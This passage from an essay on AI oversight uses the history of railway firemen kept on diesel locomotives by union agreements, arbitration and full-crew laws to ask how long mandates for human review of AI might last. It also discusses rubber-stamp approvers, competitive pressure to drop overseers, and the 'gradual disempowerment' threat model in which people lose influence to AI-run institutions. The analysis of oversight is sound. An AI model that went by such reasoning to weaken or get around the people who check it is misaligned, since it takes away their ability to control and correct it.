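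People may also value a human decision for its own sake. A prisoner who applies for parole may want a person to hear him even if a formula would be more accurate. Green's evidence on accuracy doesn't refute this argument. But the argument only supports human review if the reviewer considers the case, because a reviewer who clicks without reading hasn't heard the prisoner.

### Firemen on diesel locomotives

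The fireman's job on American railways is a clear example of a role that outlived its function. Firemen loaded fuel and tended the fire on steam locomotives. Some railways ran their first diesels without firemen in the 1920s, because a diesel locomotive has no fire.

The union secured the fireman's job on diesels before diesels were common. The *Report to the President* (1985) of Emergency Board No. 208, which Ronald Reagan appointed to investigate the dispute, traces the history. In 1937 most railways agreed to put a fireman on nearly every diesel. They then had 218 diesels and 43,624 steam locomotives, and six of the nine railways on the negotiating committee owned no diesels at all, so the promise cost them almost nothing at the time. In 1950, after a six-day strike in which the union sought a second fireman on road diesels, a new agreement kept one fireman on most locomotives, and by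 1960 the steam locomotives were gone.

okthepk.ca's *The Kellock Commission* describes a Canadian railway that ran yard diesels without firemen until 1943, then added them after talks with the unions. A royal commission later concluded that freight and yard diesels didn't need firemen, and the Canadian union agreed to let trains run without them.

American railways tried to end the rule in 1956 and again in 1959. A presidential commission held 96 days of hearings and reported in 1962 that thousands of firemen were not essential to safety or efficiency. The unions rejected its advice. With a national strike approaching in August 1963, Congress ordered the two sides into arbitration. Time magazine said Congress had never before imposed arbitration in peacetime.

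The arbitrators let the railways eliminate 90% of firemen's jobs on freight and yard diesels and let the union choose which 10% to keep. Firemen with more than ten years' service kept a job for life, those with between two and ten years were guaranteed a comparable job, and the newest got severance pay. The railways cut 18,000 firemen and paid about $36 million in separation benefits, according to a federal appeals court ruling, *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Akron & Barberton Belt Railroad Company* (Leventhal, 1967).

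According to Emergency Board No. 177's *Report to the President* (1970), the arbitrators found no evidence that the firemen were "being paid to do nothing". The firemen kept watch, made minor repairs and helped the engineer. But on freight trains a brakeman usually rode in the same cab and could keep watch instead. The arbitrators thus distinguished useful work from necessary work, a distinction that will matter for many overseers of AI.

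They also considered a fireman necessary to stop a yard locomotive if its engineer collapsed, until a machine could do it. The award allowed a yard locomotive to run without a fireman only if it had a working dead-man control, which stops the engine when the engineer lets go. In *Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen v. Bangor and Aroostook Railroad Company* (1969), the D.C. Circuit considered a small terminal in Galveston that didn't get its controls working until December 1966. The terminal could drop its firemen then, although the award had expired nine months earlier.

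The award lasted two years, and the union expected the old rules to return. Leventhal's court held that the new rules stayed in force until the two sides changed them. The union then asked for much of the lost work back. It presented statistics linking fewer firemen to more accidents, but the 1970 board found them unconvincing. The railways calculated that restoring 18,000 jobs would raise the annual cost of firemen from $179 million to $412 million, about two-thirds of the industry's net operating income.

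A 1972 agreement kept the remaining firemen mainly as trainee engineers, and no longer required a fireman on any particular freight or yard run. In 1985 the union still argued that engineers came from among the firemen, and that trained people had to be available in emergencies. That is also the best argument for keeping junior staff beside AI systems. The 1985 board answered that railways could recruit and train engineers from the rest of the train crew.

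About 5,000 firemen's jobs were left by then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Railroad Firemen’s Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*. The firemen's committees had rejected a settlement by 46 votes to 43. The board called the 22 years since the arbitration "a tribute to their bargaining efforts" and recommended that railways stop replacing firemen who left. A national agreement that October adopted this approach.

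### How long a mandate lasts

Firemen's jobs lasted 48 years after the 1937 agreement and about 25 years after the last steam locomotives. Pilots' unions kept a third person in some Boeing 737s for little more than a decade. So a strong union can protect a role for a generation, but it usually protects current jobholders better than the job itself. Most of the 18,000 job cuts came within two years of the arbitration, and those who stayed on after that mostly had guarantees.

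Laws can outlast labour agreements. The 1963 award didn't apply in states whose "full-crew" laws required a fireman. One railway removed its firemen in Michigan but had to keep them in Ohio on the same kind of locomotive. This is unusually clear evidence that the law, rather than the needs of the work, kept the Ohio firemen in their jobs. In 1970 the presidential board asked the union not to oppose the repeal of such laws.

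The mandate became vulnerable as it grew more expensive. It cost little while diesels were rare, but by 1960 it covered nearly every locomotive, and trucks were taking the railways' freight. Mandates for AI oversight could follow the same course. A rule that a person must approve each decision costs little while agents make a hundred decisions a day. If they make a million, either the rule is dropped or companies interpret it so loosely that one person can approve ten thousand decisions at once.

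A mandate is easier to defend if it states the function it protects. The dead-man rule did this, and it stopped applying to a locomotive once a device could do the job. An AI law could likewise require human approval until an automated check catches a stated share of planted errors. Contracts more often set a date. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, for example, ratified an agreement in 2025 that rules out fully automated terminals until 2030, regardless of how capable the machines become.

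Unions also need a way to stop the work. Railways took the firemen seriously because a strike could halt the trains. Overseers in the loop, who must approve payments before they go out, have similar power. Overseers on the loop have almost none, because payments continue during a strike. A company that moves an overseer from in the loop to on the loop therefore weakens her bargaining position, even if her job and pay stay the same.

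### Competition and the loss of influence

Competition makes it harder for one company to keep an overseer out of goodwill. If the packaging company spends $400 a day on approvals and its rival stops, the rival saves about $100,000 a year. Murray reports that competitive pressure leads some firms to deploy AI before they have properly checked it, and that Catalini, for the same reason, doubts governments can restrict AI to assisting people. A rule that binds every firm in a country removes this disadvantage between them, but not against foreign rivals.

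*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, extends the argument from jobs to political power. Companies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them reasonably productive and content. If AI can do the work, institutions lose that second reason to serve people, and people may lose influence without any AI system trying to seize it.

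The losses could reinforce one another. Companies that earn most of their money from AI could use that money to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws could make it easier to replace more people. Each step might look sensible, since the AI would be cheaper or better at the task. Kulveit and colleagues fear that by the time people wanted to reverse the process, they would no longer be able to.

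People with capable AI might have more influence than they do now, even without jobs. A voter's AI could read every bill, and a shareholder's could read every contract. This depends on AI that faithfully serves its user, and on ordinary people having systems comparable to those of large companies. Competition would also remain, so an honest AI adviser might still tell a company's owner to dismiss his overseers because his rivals have dismissed theirs.

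Pensioners' influence is another objection, but it shows only that some people can keep influence without being needed, not that a whole population could. Pensioners do no paid work, yet governments court their votes and protect their incomes. But they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and they hold rights they won while working.

Oil states offer a rough test of what happens when governments depend less on citizens' taxes. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that oil wealth is associated with less democratic government. Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. This evidence suggests that a sudden collapse of democracy is less likely where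 institutions are already strong. But oil states still need people to run the ministries and the police, and AI might do that work too.

The argument also shows a gap in the retention condition. If each company that drops an overseer slightly weakens people's influence, the loss is spread over the whole population and the company bears almost none of it, so no employer will keep a clerk to prevent it. A law could require employers to keep clerks, but a clerk who approves everything has no influence to preserve. For someone worried about disempowerment, the number of people who sign off matters less than whether they can refuse and whether a refusal stops anything.

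### What pushes each way

The evidence is strongest for unions and laws, because clear records show that they kept people in jobs that employers wanted to cut. It is weaker for liability, because verdicts and experiments on blame don't show whether companies hire or dismiss overseers in response. The role of customer trust is the hardest to judge, because Waymo's passengers have accepted cars without drivers but may be less nervous than the people who avoid them.

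| Driver | Direction | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Towards removal, more strongly as the AI makes fewer errors | Railways saved over $1 billion in the six years after they could cut firemen |
| Speed | Towards removal where waiting is expensive | Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old approval default |
| Market size | Towards earlier removal in large markets | By 1940 dial telephones had reached 98% of the 50 largest US cities in one sample, but 7% of the smallest |
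| Liability | Towards real checking if the company pays, and towards a nominal role if the overseer takes the blame | The Miami jury made Tesla pay despite a distracted driver, while mock jurors moved the AI's share of fault to users and victims |
| Law | Towards keeping a person, though not necessarily a useful one | One railway kept firemen in Ohio after removing them in Michigan |
| Unions | Towards delay, mainly for people already in the job | Some firemen's jobs lasted 22 years after arbitrators found them unnecessary |
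| Customer trust | Towards keeping a person at first, then less as customers gain experience | Waymo gave 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026 |
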